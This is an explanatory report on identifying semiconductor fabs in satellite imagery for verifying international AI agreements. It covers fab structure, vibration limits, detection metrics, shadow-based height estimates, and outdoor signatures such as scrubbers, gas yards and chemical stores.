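# Distinguishing semiconductor fabs from other factories in satellite imagery

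## What a chip fab is and what the image analyst has to decide

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes electronic chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A large new fab can cost more than ten billion dollars and takes years to build. The finished site is big enough to see in almost any satellite image, but it is hard to recognise as a fab because the main building looks like a large flat-roofed box from above, as do warehouses, data centres (buildings full of computers) and factories that make display panels or solar cells.

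Market analysts and journalists use satellite imagery to follow the chip industry, and governments use it to watch their rivals' factories. People who design international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently become interested too, because many of their proposals depend on keeping count of specialised chips, which is hard to do without knowing where the factories are. Few researchers have published tests of satellite methods on fabs, so much of the evidence comes from other kinds of facility, especially data centres, and may not apply to fabs.

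### How a fab makes chips

A modern fab starts with a bare wafer, usually 300 mm across, and builds circuits on it one layer at a time. A machine deposits a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive layer, the resist, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. A developer washes away part of the resist, leaving a stencil. Etching, mostly with reactive gases, removes the film wherever the stencil has gaps. The remaining resist comes off, the wafer goes through a cleaning bath, and the cycle begins again. At some points machines also fire atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the silicon to change how it conducts, or polish the surface flat. An advanced chip needs dozens of these cycles, or many hundreds of steps, and a wafer may spend about three months in the fab.

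The wafers then go for testing, cutting and packaging, often at another site and sometimes in another country. A plant that only packages finished chips is not a fab, although company announcements may call both "semiconductor plants".

The finest features on an advanced chip are far smaller than a speck of dust, so a particle too small to see can ruin a chip. Chips are therefore made in a cleanroom, a production hall where fans push air through filters to keep particles off the product. The fans and most of the machines run day and night, so the building needs constant power and cooling. Many of the process gases are dangerous. Silane catches fire on contact with air, and arsine is poisonous at very low concentrations, so the operator has to treat the exhaust before releasing it. Wafers also have to be cleaned repeatedly with very pure water, because tap water would leave more contamination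 than it removed. A large fab uses millions of litres a day.

These needs largely determine the site's layout. The subfab, one or more levels beneath the cleanroom, holds pumps, pipes, power supplies and gas treatment equipment. A waffle slab, a thick concrete floor with a grid of openings, often separates the two. It resists vibration and lets air pass down. Scrubbers remove acids, alkalis and other chemicals from the exhaust air before it leaves through stacks. The operator or a gas company makes or stores nitrogen, oxygen, hydrogen and other gases in an outdoor bulk gas yard. A central utility building houses chillers, boilers, compressors and similar equipment. Chemical stores, water treatment, an electrical substation and offices take up much of the remaining ground.

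Satellite imagery doesn't show the silicon inside a fab, so the analyst has to rely on signatures. A signature is a visible or measurable feature, or a set of them, that points to one kind of facility. A look-alike is another kind of facility that shares some of a fab's signatures.

### What a satellite image records

Optical images record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Its images show shape, roughness and metal rather than colour. Thermal images record the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, and can show that a roof or a bank of cooling equipment is hotter than its surroundings.

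For all of them, the basic measure of detail is the ground sample distance, the width on the ground of one image pixel. At a ground sample distance of 10 m, a fab building of 200 by 400 m covers 20 by 40 pixels, or 800 pixels, which is plenty to show that a large building is there and roughly what shape it is. At 0.3 m, the same roof covers nearly 900,000 pixels.

An exhaust stack on that roof might be 1.5 m wide. At a resolution of 0.3 m, it is 5 pixels across, enough to notice and perhaps to count alongside its neighbours. At 10 m, it fills less than 2 per cent of a single pixel's area and can't be seen because its brightness mixes with that of the surrounding roof. At 100 m, which is realistic for some public thermal sensors, even the building covers only 8 pixels. An image can therefore be sharp enough to show the factory but too coarse to show the equipment that would indicate what sort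 of factory it is.

Revisit time is the interval between opportunities to image the same place. Usable optical images can be less frequent, since cloud can spoil several passes in a row. One usable image every few weeks is normally enough to follow construction that lasts years, but catching the delivery of a particular machine would take very frequent imaging or luck.

### Finding, identifying and monitoring

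"Detecting" a fab covers at least three tasks, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

Finding fabs, usually called broad-area search, means starting with a territory and no address and producing a list of candidate sites. Showing that the list is complete is difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof, because showing that an object exists is often easy, while showing that no such object exists takes a great deal of evidence of different kinds. One good image can establish that a country has a fab at a certain place, but not that it has no others.

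To identify a fab, the analyst starts with a building's address and has to decide whether the building is a fab or one of the look-alikes. Fine image detail matters more for this task than broad coverage.

In monitoring, the analyst already knows the site is a fab and wants to know whether it has opened, expanded or shut down. The natural tool is change detection, which finds places that look different in images taken at different times. It also helps a search by picking out new construction.

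Epoch AI, a research group, has built a catalogue of large AI data centres that shows why the distinction matters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how Epoch AI took candidates from public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. The images helped to identify the sites and perhaps to monitor them, but others had already done most of the work of finding them.

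The history of nuclear inspection also gives little support to the idea that an analyst scanning a map will find a secret plant unaided. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the four states where the International Atomic Energy Agency had investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency found none of the four cases mainly through its ordinary procedures. In Syria, North Korea and Iran it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence services, and in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Baker notes that almost all of these examples concern states that had not accepted the agency's stronger inspection rules, so the record may understate what inspectors can do. The tips may also have rested partly on images from the intelligence services' own satellites.

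Correctly identifying a building as a fab doesn't establish whether it can make advanced chips. Fabs that can would matter most to an AI agreement, but the best evidence of that capability is indoors. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors look for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the latest chips, and use the number of machines or the floor area to put an upper bound on output. An analyst can estimate floor area from satellite images but can't see the machines.

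### Recall, precision and F1

Recall and precision describe most of the performance of a search for fabs, or of any automatic method that sorts buildings into kinds. Recall is the share of real targets that the method finds, and precision is the share of the sites it flags that are real targets. In a hypothetical example, a program examines 1,000 large industrial sites, 20 of which are fabs, and flags 40 as fabs.

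| | Program raises an alarm | Program raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Site is a fab | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Site is something else | 24 | 956 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Recall is 16/20, or 0.80. Precision is 16/40, or 0.40, so most of the alarms are false. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / 1.20 ≈ 0.53

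The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a program cannot get a high F1 by raising an alarm at every site. High accuracy is much easier to get. The program gets 972 of the 1,000 sites right, an accuracy of 97.2 per cent, but a program that found nothing because it never raised an alarm would score 98 per cent.

Researchers often evaluate methods that distinguish several classes by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. In this example, the F1 of about 0.99 for "something else" raises macro-F1 to a respectable-looking 0.76, despite the weak result for fabs. The F1 for fabs alone is a better measure of how well the method identifies them.

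How much precision an analyst needs depends on what follows an alarm. Twenty-four false alarms are no great burden if checking each one takes ten minutes with a sharper image, but they could wreck the arrangement if each one leads to a challenge inspection, in which one state demands to visit a site it suspects. Precision falls when fabs are rarer among the sites being searched than they were in the test.

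Recall is hard to measure because it requires a count of all the real targets, including those that nobody found. Researchers can measure it on known fabs, but the owners of those fabs mostly had no reason to hide them, so the result may overstate how well a method would find hidden ones. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres allows a rough comparison, since the group also has an estimate of the world total. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the facilities it identified house 15 per cent of some 20.2 million advanced AI chips, which is a kind of recall measured by chips rather than sites. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a more thorough search would presumably find a larger share.

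### What proposals for AI agreements say about finding fabs

Most of these proposals would control AI through its hardware, because inspectors can count chips and production depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the EUV machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, argues that watching new production is insufficient because so many chips already exist. But a register of known chips could also be misleading if some fabs are secret, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the money and skilled people a country puts into its known fabs are not available for secret ones, which allows at least a rough estimate of how much it could hide.

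In their summary, Wasil and colleagues list semiconductor manufacturing, along with unauthorised data centres, as something remote sensing could detect through "visual and thermal signatures". But their discussion of remote sensing covers only the signs of a data centre, such as specialised cooling units, the movement of computing equipment and the heat of working processors, and gives no signature for a fab. They discuss fabs again under on-site inspections, which need the host country's consent.

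Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that satellite images may help to detect the construction of fabs. They rate the feasibility as high, with less than a year of preparation, and cite two earlier works in support, one of them the paper by Wasil and colleagues. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cites the same paper and proposes watching for the construction of new fabs. It also proposes using satellite images to check that a closed fab stays closed, but monitoring a known site is much easier than finding a new one. The published case for finding fabs by satellite therefore relies partly on an untested claim in one line of a summary.

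Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about data centres, which they think may be hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings in satellite imagery. Fabs would probably pose the same difficulty. Scher and Thiergart seem to have other reasons for their confidence about secret chip production. They propose that important producers register their plants and that intelligence agencies look for unregistered ones using satellites, human sources and other information. They also judge that building a whole chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult".

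Other authors give satellites a smaller role. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that a scheme based on chips that block forbidden work would first require someone to find the fabs, probably through non-technical methods and satellite images. Elsewhere they list satellite images among supplementary measures that are too narrow or too easy to evade to be enough alone, but that discussion covers only hidden data centres. Harack and colleagues suggest tracing EUV machines and other specialised supplies to identify all the relevant fabs, but do not develop the idea far. Baker's 2023 plan is still the clearest for undeclared fabs. States would look for signs of secret construction with national technical means, which are methods such as satellites that need no permission from the observed country. They would also monitor sales by the fabs' suppliers,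 and use challenge inspections to settle suspicions about particular sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six included satellite surveillance to find hidden computing capacity and three included fab inspections. They think a covert fab could not make the most advanced AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex to build in secret. Smaller covert fabs would become feasible if less powerful chips became enough for dangerous systems, though they expect these fabs would still be larger and easier to detect than the data centres that inspectors would then have to find. They estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly 10 megawatts and might miss smaller ones, but they give no such figure for fabs.

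A fab's size probably makes it easier to find, since a building of several hectares is hard to hide, but size is much less useful for identifying the building as a fab. Warehouses are just as large and far more common, and a state might be able to conceal a fab by making it look like one.

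## The fab building: cleanroom, subfab and vibration-resistant structure

A fab's roof can look much like a warehouse's, but a warehouse is mostly one tall room, while a fab is a stack of deep floors, with fans at the top, the cleanroom in the middle, and pumps and pipes below. Most of the building's shape comes from the need to circulate air through the stack day and night and to keep the floor under the machines almost motionless.

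### From the roof to the foundation

Companies count the levels differently. Intel counts four levels in its fab building: a utility level with power panels and other general equipment, a subfab with vacuum pumps and chemical valve boxes, the cleanroom, and the fan deck and service space above it. Charlton (1997), in *Framing Systems for Microelectronic Facilities*, describes the typical American fab of the 1990s as a three-storey building with a single subfab at the bottom.

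The fan deck usually sits inside the roof structure. In Charlton's account, steel trusses (deep frames that can cross a wide space without columns) span the cleanroom. Each is a full storey deep, at least 4.6 m. The trusses support a floor for fans, air-conditioning equipment and transformers at the bottom and the roof at the top. Charlton recommends a depth of about a tenth of the span, so a 4.6 m truss suits a span of roughly 46 m. A column in the middle would shorten the span and save steel, but it would also carry vibration from the fans and roof down to the cleanroom. The largest new fabs are probably too wide for a single span, so their designers have to put some columns inside and keep them from transmitting vibration to the production floor.

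Fans push air down through filters in the cleanroom ceiling in a uniform stream, which carries particles to the floor instead of from one machine to the next. According to Formaspace, a supplier of laboratory and cleanroom furniture, the air leaves through small holes in a raised floor and then returns to the filters. In many fabs, it first passes through the openings in the waffle slab, moves sideways underneath, and rises through shafts at the edges. Where the air passes through the upper part of the subfab, that space has to be fairly clean too.

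Cleanrooms circulate a great deal of air. At RFAB, a Texas Instruments fab in Texas, filter units cover 25 per cent of the ceiling, according to R&D World. If a cleanroom of 55,700 m² had the same coverage and air left the filters at 0.4 m/s, the fans would move about 5,600 m³ every second. Forcing that much air through shallow ducts would take more power and cause more noise and vibration. Designers therefore leave tall open spaces, called plenums, above and below the cleanroom, where the air can move slowly.

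The cleanroom needs height for the machines and, in modern fabs, for the small vehicles that carry boxes of wafers along tracks under the ceiling. Most of what the machines need, including gas, chemicals, water and power, comes up through the floor, and waste goes back down. Exhaust air often goes down as well, then leaves the building for the scrubbers and stacks. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, says a fab can have up to 2,000 machines and well over 100,000 supply and disposal points, or more than 50 per machine.

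Kuehne+Nagel, a logistics company, explains that fabs put pumps and other support equipment beneath or beside the cleanroom to keep heat, noise and contaminants away from the wafers. Placing the pumps directly underneath is convenient because each needs only a short pipe to the machine it serves. The subfab must be tall enough to fit layers of pipes, ducts and cables between the pumps and the slab above, with room for workers to replace a pump. Some fabs put the pumps on one level and the larger electrical and water systems on another.

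The fab stands on a heavy foundation. At Clay, New York, where the memory-chip maker Micron plans four fabs, builders would drill piers down to bedrock and pour concrete slabs over them, according to the CHIPS Program Office's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025). The office runs the US government's subsidies for chip factories, and its environmental reviews are among the best public sources on the size of new fabs.

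### How still the floor has to be

Gendreau and Amick, in *Micro-Vibration and Noise Design*, treat vibration as a contaminant, like dust. Too much can spoil chips, slow production or limit how fine a pattern a machine can make. Brownjohn, in *Vibration control of sensitive manufacturing facilities*, describes a memory-chip manufacturer that installed electron microscopes one floor above the ground to check the tracks on its chips. The building was swaying, which made the image wobble by one or two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), about the width of a track.

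Designers usually set limits with the generic vibration criteria, or VC curves. Engineers measure how fast the floor moves in three directions and split the record into frequency bands, each a third of an octave wide. The root-mean-square velocity, a kind of average speed, must be within the limit in every band. Each step from VC-A to VC-G halves the permitted velocity, apart from rounding. The uses below come from *Vibration Criteria VC and Nano* (2023), a guide from Metra Mess- und Frequenztechnik, a German maker of vibration sensors.

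| Criterion | Limit (µm/s) | Typical use |
|---|---:|---|
| VC-A | 50 | Microscopes magnifying 400 times |
| VC-B | 25 | Inspection instruments and some lithography machines |
| VC-C | 12.5 | Most lithography and inspection machines |
| VC-D | 6.25 | Good electron microscopes and electron-beam systems |
| VC-E | 3.1 | Equipment of the highest precision |
| VC-F | 1.6 | Exceptionally still research rooms |
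| VC-G | 0.8 | Exceptionally still research rooms |

People begin to feel vibration at 100 to 200 µm/s, so even a VC-A floor feels still. For a steady vibration, displacement is velocity divided by 2π times the frequency, so VC-D's 6.25 µm/s means a movement of about 0.1 µm at 10 Hz. Metra advises against using VC-F and VC-G as design targets because they are so hard to achieve.

By this table, lithography needs VC-B or VC-C, but fab designers often aim for a stricter level. Newport's *Environmental Vibration Criteria* places the goal for much fab design between VC-D and VC-E. Charlton's strictest figure, 125 microinches per second, is the VC-E limit in American units. One likely reason is that a building outlasts several generations of machines, and stiffening a floor after production has begun would be very expensive. The table is only a general guide. Daeil Systems, which sells vibration-isolation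 equipment, warns that the machine manufacturer's own specification takes precedence.

In an early account of the criteria, Gordon and Ungar trace them partly to measurements of sensitive machines and partly to fab operators' experience. They found that vertical vibration was almost always about three to ten times stronger than horizontal vibration (10 to 20 decibels), and concluded that designers could usually neglect the horizontal vibration. Brownjohn's swaying factory is an exception. He warns against underestimating sway from the wind, especially since a floor designer can make the beams stiff vertically and forget about sideways movement.

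The VC-E vibration limit is easiest to meet on a slab resting directly on the ground. A fab instead puts its sensitive machines on a suspended floor above a cellar full of pumps, called the subfab. To get the benefits of a subfab, the owner has to pay for an exceptionally stiff and heavy floor.

### Thick slabs, close columns and quiet sites

Brownjohn lists roads, railways, construction work and gusts of wind among the outside sources of vibration that reach a fab's machines. Inside, pumps and fans run continuously and people walk about, though clean suits slow them down. Lorries shake the ground mainly at frequencies up to about 14 Hz. A floor vibrates most when something shakes it at its natural frequency, the rate at which it would vibrate after a knock, so designers try to keep that frequency well above those of traffic and footsteps. Charlton gives natural frequencies of 5 to 8 Hz for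 an office floor and about 50 Hz for a fab floor with demanding vibration limits.

A simple formula, which its developers fitted to measurements in fabs, predicts how much a person's footsteps will shake a floor:

V ≈ C / (k × f)

Here V is the root-mean-square velocity, k is the floor's stiffness (the force needed to push a point down by a given distance), f is its natural frequency and C is a constant, about 7 × 10⁴ N/s² for this type of structure. Brownjohn tried the formula on a proposed fab floor with a stiffness of 220 million newtons per metre and a natural frequency of about 21 Hz. It gave 17.4 µm/s, which meets VC-B but not the stricter VC-C. A detailed computer simulation of someone walking gave 8 µm/s, which meets VC-C. So even an engineer with the full drawings may be unsure which criterion a floor will meet.

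The designer would have to multiply k × f by about 2.8 to get from 17.4 µm/s to the VC-D limit of 6.25 µm/s. In a simple beam, stiffness (k) falls with the cube of the span and natural frequency (f) with its square, so k × f falls with the fifth power, and shortening the span by a fifth would triple it. In a solid beam, k × f also rises with the fourth power of the depth, so a beam 30 per cent deeper would have nearly the same effect. Real floors gain less because the columns and cross-beams also bend, but the calculation explains why fabs have closely spaced columns and deep slabs. Mass helps too, since a footstep moves a heavy floor less than a light one.

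The floor in Brownjohn's example has 9 by 8 m bays and stands on concrete columns 1 m square and 8 m tall. Fab floors of this kind typically have ribs more than 1 m deep. Charlton calculates that a steel floor would need beams no more than 2.4 m apart, with spans of only 4.9 m, to be nearly as stiff as a concrete waffle floor. The columns in the rest of the fab stand on a grid of roughly 9.8 m, about twice that span. Intel limits some of this expense by making the floor extra thick only on the lithography side of the building.

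Designers also leave a narrow gap, called an isolation joint, around the cleanroom structure so that lifts, doors and people in the offices don't shake it directly. The outer building then takes the force of the wind. Brownjohn cautions that these joints may do little to reduce vibration below about 10 Hz, and he found no good evidence that trenches or rows of buried piles block ground vibration.

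Distance is the best protection from traffic vibration, and engineers commonly measure vibration on an empty site before construction. Still, a nearby railway does not rule out a fab. Brownjohn recorded the same express train at one spot in a vibration-sensitive building during construction and again after completion, and the vibration was at least halved in the finished building. At Clay, Micron plans a rail spur close to the campus to bring in fill for construction. A quiet site makes a fab only slightly more plausible, because many other factories have quiet sites too.

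Tata Consulting Engineers' *Why Vibration Isolation Matters in Semiconductor Fabs and OSAT Facilities* explains that the vibration criteria set a performance target but don't specify the structure needed to meet it. Even an analyst who learned the thickness of a slab couldn't work out from it which machines stood on top.

### The dimensions of real fabs

Each Clay fab would cover about 111,500 m² of ground (1.2 million square feet) and rise to about 45 m, with a few small rooftop structures reaching 49 m. ConstructConnect, a construction news and data company, reports that the final review kept the floor areas but delayed the opening of the first two fabs by two to three years. According to NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*, the subsidy office approved funding for the project in December 2025.

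Micron designed its new fab in Boise, Idaho, to be almost the same size. The CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* (2024) describes a four-storey building whose cleanroom is expected to be the largest ever built in the United States. RFAB is older and smaller, and its designers aimed to build it for 30 per cent less than a similar fab a few miles away.

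| Fab | Building footprint | Production space | Height or levels |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Micron, Clay (each of four planned fabs) | 111,500 m² | 55,700 m² of cleanroom | About 45 m, with rooftop structures up to 49 m |
| Micron ID1, Boise | About 111,500 m² | About 55,700 m² of cleanroom | Four storeys |
| Texas Instruments RFAB, Texas | Not given | 26,400 m² of open fab floor | Two-level fab |

Even within this small group, production area varies by a factor of two. Charlton's figures from 1997 are much lower, at about 5,600 to 7,400 m² per cleanroom, so each of Micron's new cleanrooms has about 7.5 to 10 times the area. A search program trained only on recent, very large fabs could easily miss an older one.

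At both Micron sites, the cleanroom area is half the footprint. Micron lists another 26,900 m² per fab at Clay as cleanroom support space. Wasil and colleagues suggested using floor area to put an upper bound on a fab's output, and an analyst can use roof area for this if they know how many cleanroom levels are underneath. But roof area would overestimate the cleanroom area by a factor of two at either Micron site, and the right correction for another company's fab could be quite different.

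A complete building also doesn't mean that a fab is working. Builders finished RFAB in 2006, but it didn't produce its first wafer until 2010. During those roughly four years, an analyst could have correctly identified the building as a fab but wrongly counted it as producing wafers.

### What the finished building shows from above

The footprint is the easiest feature to measure. Charlton gives typical length-to-width ratios of 1.8 to 3, because production equipment stands in long lines. At those ratios, a building with the area of a Clay fab would measure between about 250 by 450 m and 190 by 580 m. The ratio rules out some very long or L-shaped buildings, but few large warehouses.

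A vertical image shows almost nothing of the walls, but one taken at an angle may show long walls without windows. Daylight warms cleanroom air unevenly and can expose the light-sensitive resist. Exyte says it can hold the air temperature to within 0.001 °C. Many factories have windowless walls, so the contrast with the offices is more useful. At Clay, each fab would have its own administration building, about 32 m tall with a footprint of 11,100 m². A tall blank block beside a smaller block with rows of windows is more consistent with a fab than with a warehouse, which needs few office workers for its size.

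Charlton mentions roll-up doors high in the outer wall as another possible clue. Some fabs have them between the roof trusses so that fans and other machinery on the fan deck can be replaced. A sharp oblique image might show such a door many metres above the ground, too high for a lorry to use. Other fabs move this machinery in different ways, so the lack of a visible door is only weak evidence that a building is not a fab.

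Some fabs have large air-handling units on the roof, while others put much of this machinery in a central utility building. Roof clutter such as ducts, stacks and small equipment rooms is a reason to look more closely, but a fairly bare roof doesn't rule out a fab because the main circulation fans can be just beneath it. Fabs also don't all have the same stack of floors. RFAB, for example, has a two-level design.

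Links between buildings can be more informative. Micron would join the four fabs at Clay one after another into a continuous "spine" so production can flow between them. Buildings for electrical tests on the finished wafers would also have some cleanroom space on the upper floor. Enclosed upper-level bridges are worth noting because they let people or wafers move between buildings without going outdoors. Hospitals and airports have enclosed bridges too, but an ordinary warehouse has little use for one.

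A fab needs few truck docks (doors where lorries back up to load) for its size. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 g, so 100,000 of them, a large month's output, weigh about 13 tonnes without packaging. Micron also plans to rent 33,000 to 46,000 m² of warehouse space up to 20 miles (32 km) from its Clay campus, which should reduce the need for docks at the fabs. Chemical deliveries add traffic, but they go largely to other buildings. A huge building with docks all along one side is more likely to be a distribution warehouse.

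Ordinary optical images of a finished fab do not show the features that define it: the cleanroom and its filters, the waffle slab, the subfab, the isolation joint, the columns and the machines. An analyst may see the slab and columns during construction, before the roof goes on, but otherwise has to infer them from the building's exterior.

### Measuring height from a shadow

Height is one of the few clues to the stack of floors inside, and a single sharp image is often enough to measure it. On level ground, a vertical wall and its shadow form two sides of a right triangle, so

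h = L × tan(sun elevation)

where h is the building's height and L is the length of the shadow from the foot of the wall to the tip, measured in the direction the sunlight travels. The satellite company normally supplies the sun's elevation with the image.

Suppose a fab like those planned for Clay appears in an image with a ground sample distance of 0.3 m, taken when the sun is 40° above the horizon. The shadow is 179 pixels long, so its length L is 53.7 m. Multiplying L by the tangent of 40°, 0.839, gives a height of 45.1 m. Misplacing the shadow's tip by one pixel changes this estimate by 0.3 × 0.839, or about 0.25 m. With 10 m pixels, the same error would change it by 8.4 m, enough to add or remove a whole floor from the estimate.

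A lower sun reduces the height error caused by each pixel of error in the shadow's length. With the sun at 20°, the shadow would be about 124 m long, and a one-pixel error would change the height estimate by only 0.11 m. But long shadows are more likely to fall across other buildings, especially on a crowded campus, and the formula then gives the wrong height unless the analyst allows for the height of whatever the shadow hits.

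The viewing angle can cause a much larger error. If the satellite looks from the same side as the sun, 20° from vertical, the building hides the first 45.1 × tan 20°, or about 16 m, of its own shadow. An analyst who measured only the visible part would get a height of 31 m. The analyst can avoid this error by locating the hidden foot of the wall from the building's visible corners, or by using an image taken from another direction. Sloping ground causes a smaller error. If the ground falls away from the wall by 2 m in every 100, the shadow lengthens and the estimate is about 1 m too high.

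Equipment rooms on the roof can affect the result if they are near the edge. Those at Clay would rise up to 3.7 m above the main roof. With the sun at 40°, a room of that height would lengthen the shadow on the ground only if it stood within about 4.4 m of the roof's edge, measured along the sun's direction. Further back, its shadow would fall on the roof. A small bump in an otherwise straight shadow probably comes from a rooftop structure, and the analyst should measure the main roof's shadow beside the bump.

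The number of levels can't be estimated as precisely as the height. If the Clay fabs have four storeys, as the Boise fab does, each averages about 11 m. The columns in Brownjohn's five-level example are 8 m tall, and at 8 m per level a height of 45 m would allow five or six levels. The height therefore suggests four to six tall levels, and a better image wouldn't narrow the range. An office building of the same height would have about eleven storeys, with rows of windows. A blank wall 45 m high is good evidence against offices, though some automated warehouses with very tall racks can reach a similar height.

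A fab also does not have to be that tall. One with an 8 m subfab, an 8 m cleanroom and trusses 4.6 m deep above them would be only about 21 m high. If the subfab were in a basement, the building would be lower and cast a shorter shadow.

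## The plant around the building: scrubbers, gas yards, chemical stores and utilities

At Clay, the utility buildings, gas yards, chemical stores, substations and water treatment would cover about 222,000 m² per fab, twice the fab's own footprint, according to areas listed by the CHIPS Program Office. Some of this equipment has to stand outdoors, so it is often better evidence of what a large plain building does than the roof is. To use that evidence, an analyst needs an interpretation key, a table that links each process step to something visible in an image.

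### How researchers built a key for uranium mills

Research on identifying uranium mills, which turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, is a useful model for identifying fabs. In *Identification of Uranium Mill Sites from Open Source Satellite Images*, Chandrashekar, Sundaresan and Jasani (2015) started with 13 known mills in nine countries. They used public documents to work out the sequence of processes at each mill, then searched satellite images, mostly from Google Earth, for the equipment used in each step.

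| Step in the mill | Visible evidence | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaching: acid or alkali dissolves the uranium | Leach tanks, acid plants, sulphur heaps, storage tanks, chimneys or smoke | At least one clue at all 13 mills |
| Settling: a series of tanks separates the liquid from the solids | Large round tanks | 11 of 13 mills |
| Solvent extraction | Identical buildings in a row, with a solvent tank | 4 of the 8 mills that use it |
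| Ion exchange | Groups of columns | 4 of the 5 mills that use it or a close variant |
| Precipitation with ammonia | Ammonia tanks of a characteristic shape | 7 mills |
| Drying and packing | Nothing distinctive | No mills |

Chandrashekar and colleagues call settling tanks the most commonly visible feature, although their results record them at 11 mills and acid or alkali storage at 12. Settling tanks are much more specific to mills, because storage tanks are common at all sorts of factories. Of the two mills without visible settling tanks, one had them indoors and the other used a different process.

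Several other metals need processing similar to uranium's. At Nchanga in Zambia, a plant that recovers copper from mining waste has the same leaching, settling and solvent extraction steps as a uranium mill. The researchers could tell it apart by its last step, depositing the copper with an electric current, which takes place in a very long, recognisable building. They used these differences to build a decision tree that first tests for the uranium sequence and then rules out similar plants.

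The study is more useful for building a key than for judging how well one performs. The researchers knew what all 13 sites were and did not test the key on other, unlabelled factories, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. Even if the mills were a random sample, 11 out of 13 would be consistent with a true rate from about 55 to 98 per cent. A correctly identified tank can also mislead. The study records ammonia tanks at Rabbit Lake in Canada, although that mill had replaced ammonia with hydrogen peroxide in 1986.

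The method should transfer to fabs because their needs are also well known, and many require particular equipment. The main difference is that a mill does much of its processing outdoors, while a fab makes its chips entirely in the cleanroom. A key for fabs therefore has to rely on what enters and leaves the building, much as sulphur heaps and acid tanks indicated leaching inside a closed building. Nothing outside a fab is as specific to chipmaking as settling tanks are to certain kinds of ore processing.

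### Exhaust ducts, scrubbers and stacks

Exhaust from many of a fab's machines first passes through a small treatment unit nearby. According to Micron's *Response to NOIA Comments* (2025), a reply to New York's environmental regulator about the Clay air permit, there is often one such unit per machine. A fab with close to 2,000 machines, Exyte's upper figure, could have hundreds of these units, all hidden indoors.

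The exhaust then enters large shared ducts, with separate ones for acids, ammonia and solvents. If hydrogen chloride and ammonia mixed, they would form ammonium chloride, a white solid that could block the duct. Solvent vapours can burn, and water doesn't remove many of them well. Even within a single stream, by-products can condense and clog the pipes, so fabs heat some exhaust lines, as MKS's *Semiconductor Fab Utilities Overview* explains.

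In a typical acid scrubber, the exhaust rises through a bed of plastic packing while slightly alkaline water trickles down over it and absorbs the acid. An ammonia scrubber works the same way but with slightly acidic water. Many fabs collect solvent vapour on a slowly turning wheel of absorbent material. A small stream of hot air drives the vapour off the wheel and into a burner.

From above, a bank of scrubbers looks like a row of round or box-shaped vessels, each with a thick duct leading in and a stack leading out. Acid and ammonia scrubbers look nearly the same, so an image can't show which is which. Solvent equipment is boxier and usually stands apart. Two or three groups of differently shaped treatment equipment would be consistent with a fab's separate exhaust streams, but a chemical works could have the same arrangement.

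Stacks are also hard to count. In its air-quality modelling for Clay, the CHIPS Program Office treats the stacks for chemical vapour deposition, which grows thin films from gases, as pairs because they are less than one stack diameter apart. A 1 m gap between two 1.5 m-wide stacks is about three pixels wide at a ground sample distance of 0.3 m, but only one pixel wide at 1 m, where the pair would probably look like a single object. The design includes spare stacks, so even a perfect count would overstate how many were running.

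### The gas yard

A large fab uses so much nitrogen that it often makes sense to produce it on site. An air-separation plant cools air until it liquefies, then separates the gases by their boiling points (−196 °C for nitrogen, −186 °C for argon and −183 °C for oxygen). Argon and oxygen boil only three degrees apart, so separating them takes many stages stacked in a tall column. An insulated casing called a cold box surrounds the column.

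At Clay, the columns would stand 52 m high, taller than the fabs, and each of the four gas yards would cover about 42,000 m². The two columns planned at Boise would be 56 m high, according to the CHIPS Program Office.

A vertical image shows only the top of a column, perhaps 4 m across, so the shadow is easier to find. With the sun 40° above the horizon, a 52 m column casts a shadow 62 m long. At a ground sample distance of 3 m, the shadow is a dark line about 20 pixels long and just over one pixel wide, which an analyst could notice on clear ground. At 10 m, it would be 6 pixels long but less than half a pixel wide, and easy to miss.

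Reserve tanks of liquid nitrogen and oxygen usually stand near the column, along with vaporisers, which are racks of finned tubes or heated water baths that turn the liquid back into gas. Air contains almost no hydrogen, so hydrogen has to come from elsewhere, often on tube trailers, which are lorry trailers that carry a bundle of long steel cylinders. The operator may leave a full trailer connected and take the empty one away, so several trailers parked side by side next to pipework are a better sign than a single one on a road.

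### Chemical stores and silane

The new Boise fab would receive an average of about 1,360 tonnes of acids, 910 tonnes of alkalis, 450 tonnes of solvents and 90 tonnes of gases every month. In 20-tonne loads, that would take about five lorries a day. If each stayed for two hours, a single image would show fewer than one on average. Some chemicals come in drums and on pallets, so the real number of lorries would be higher, but many of the extra ones would look like any other delivery.

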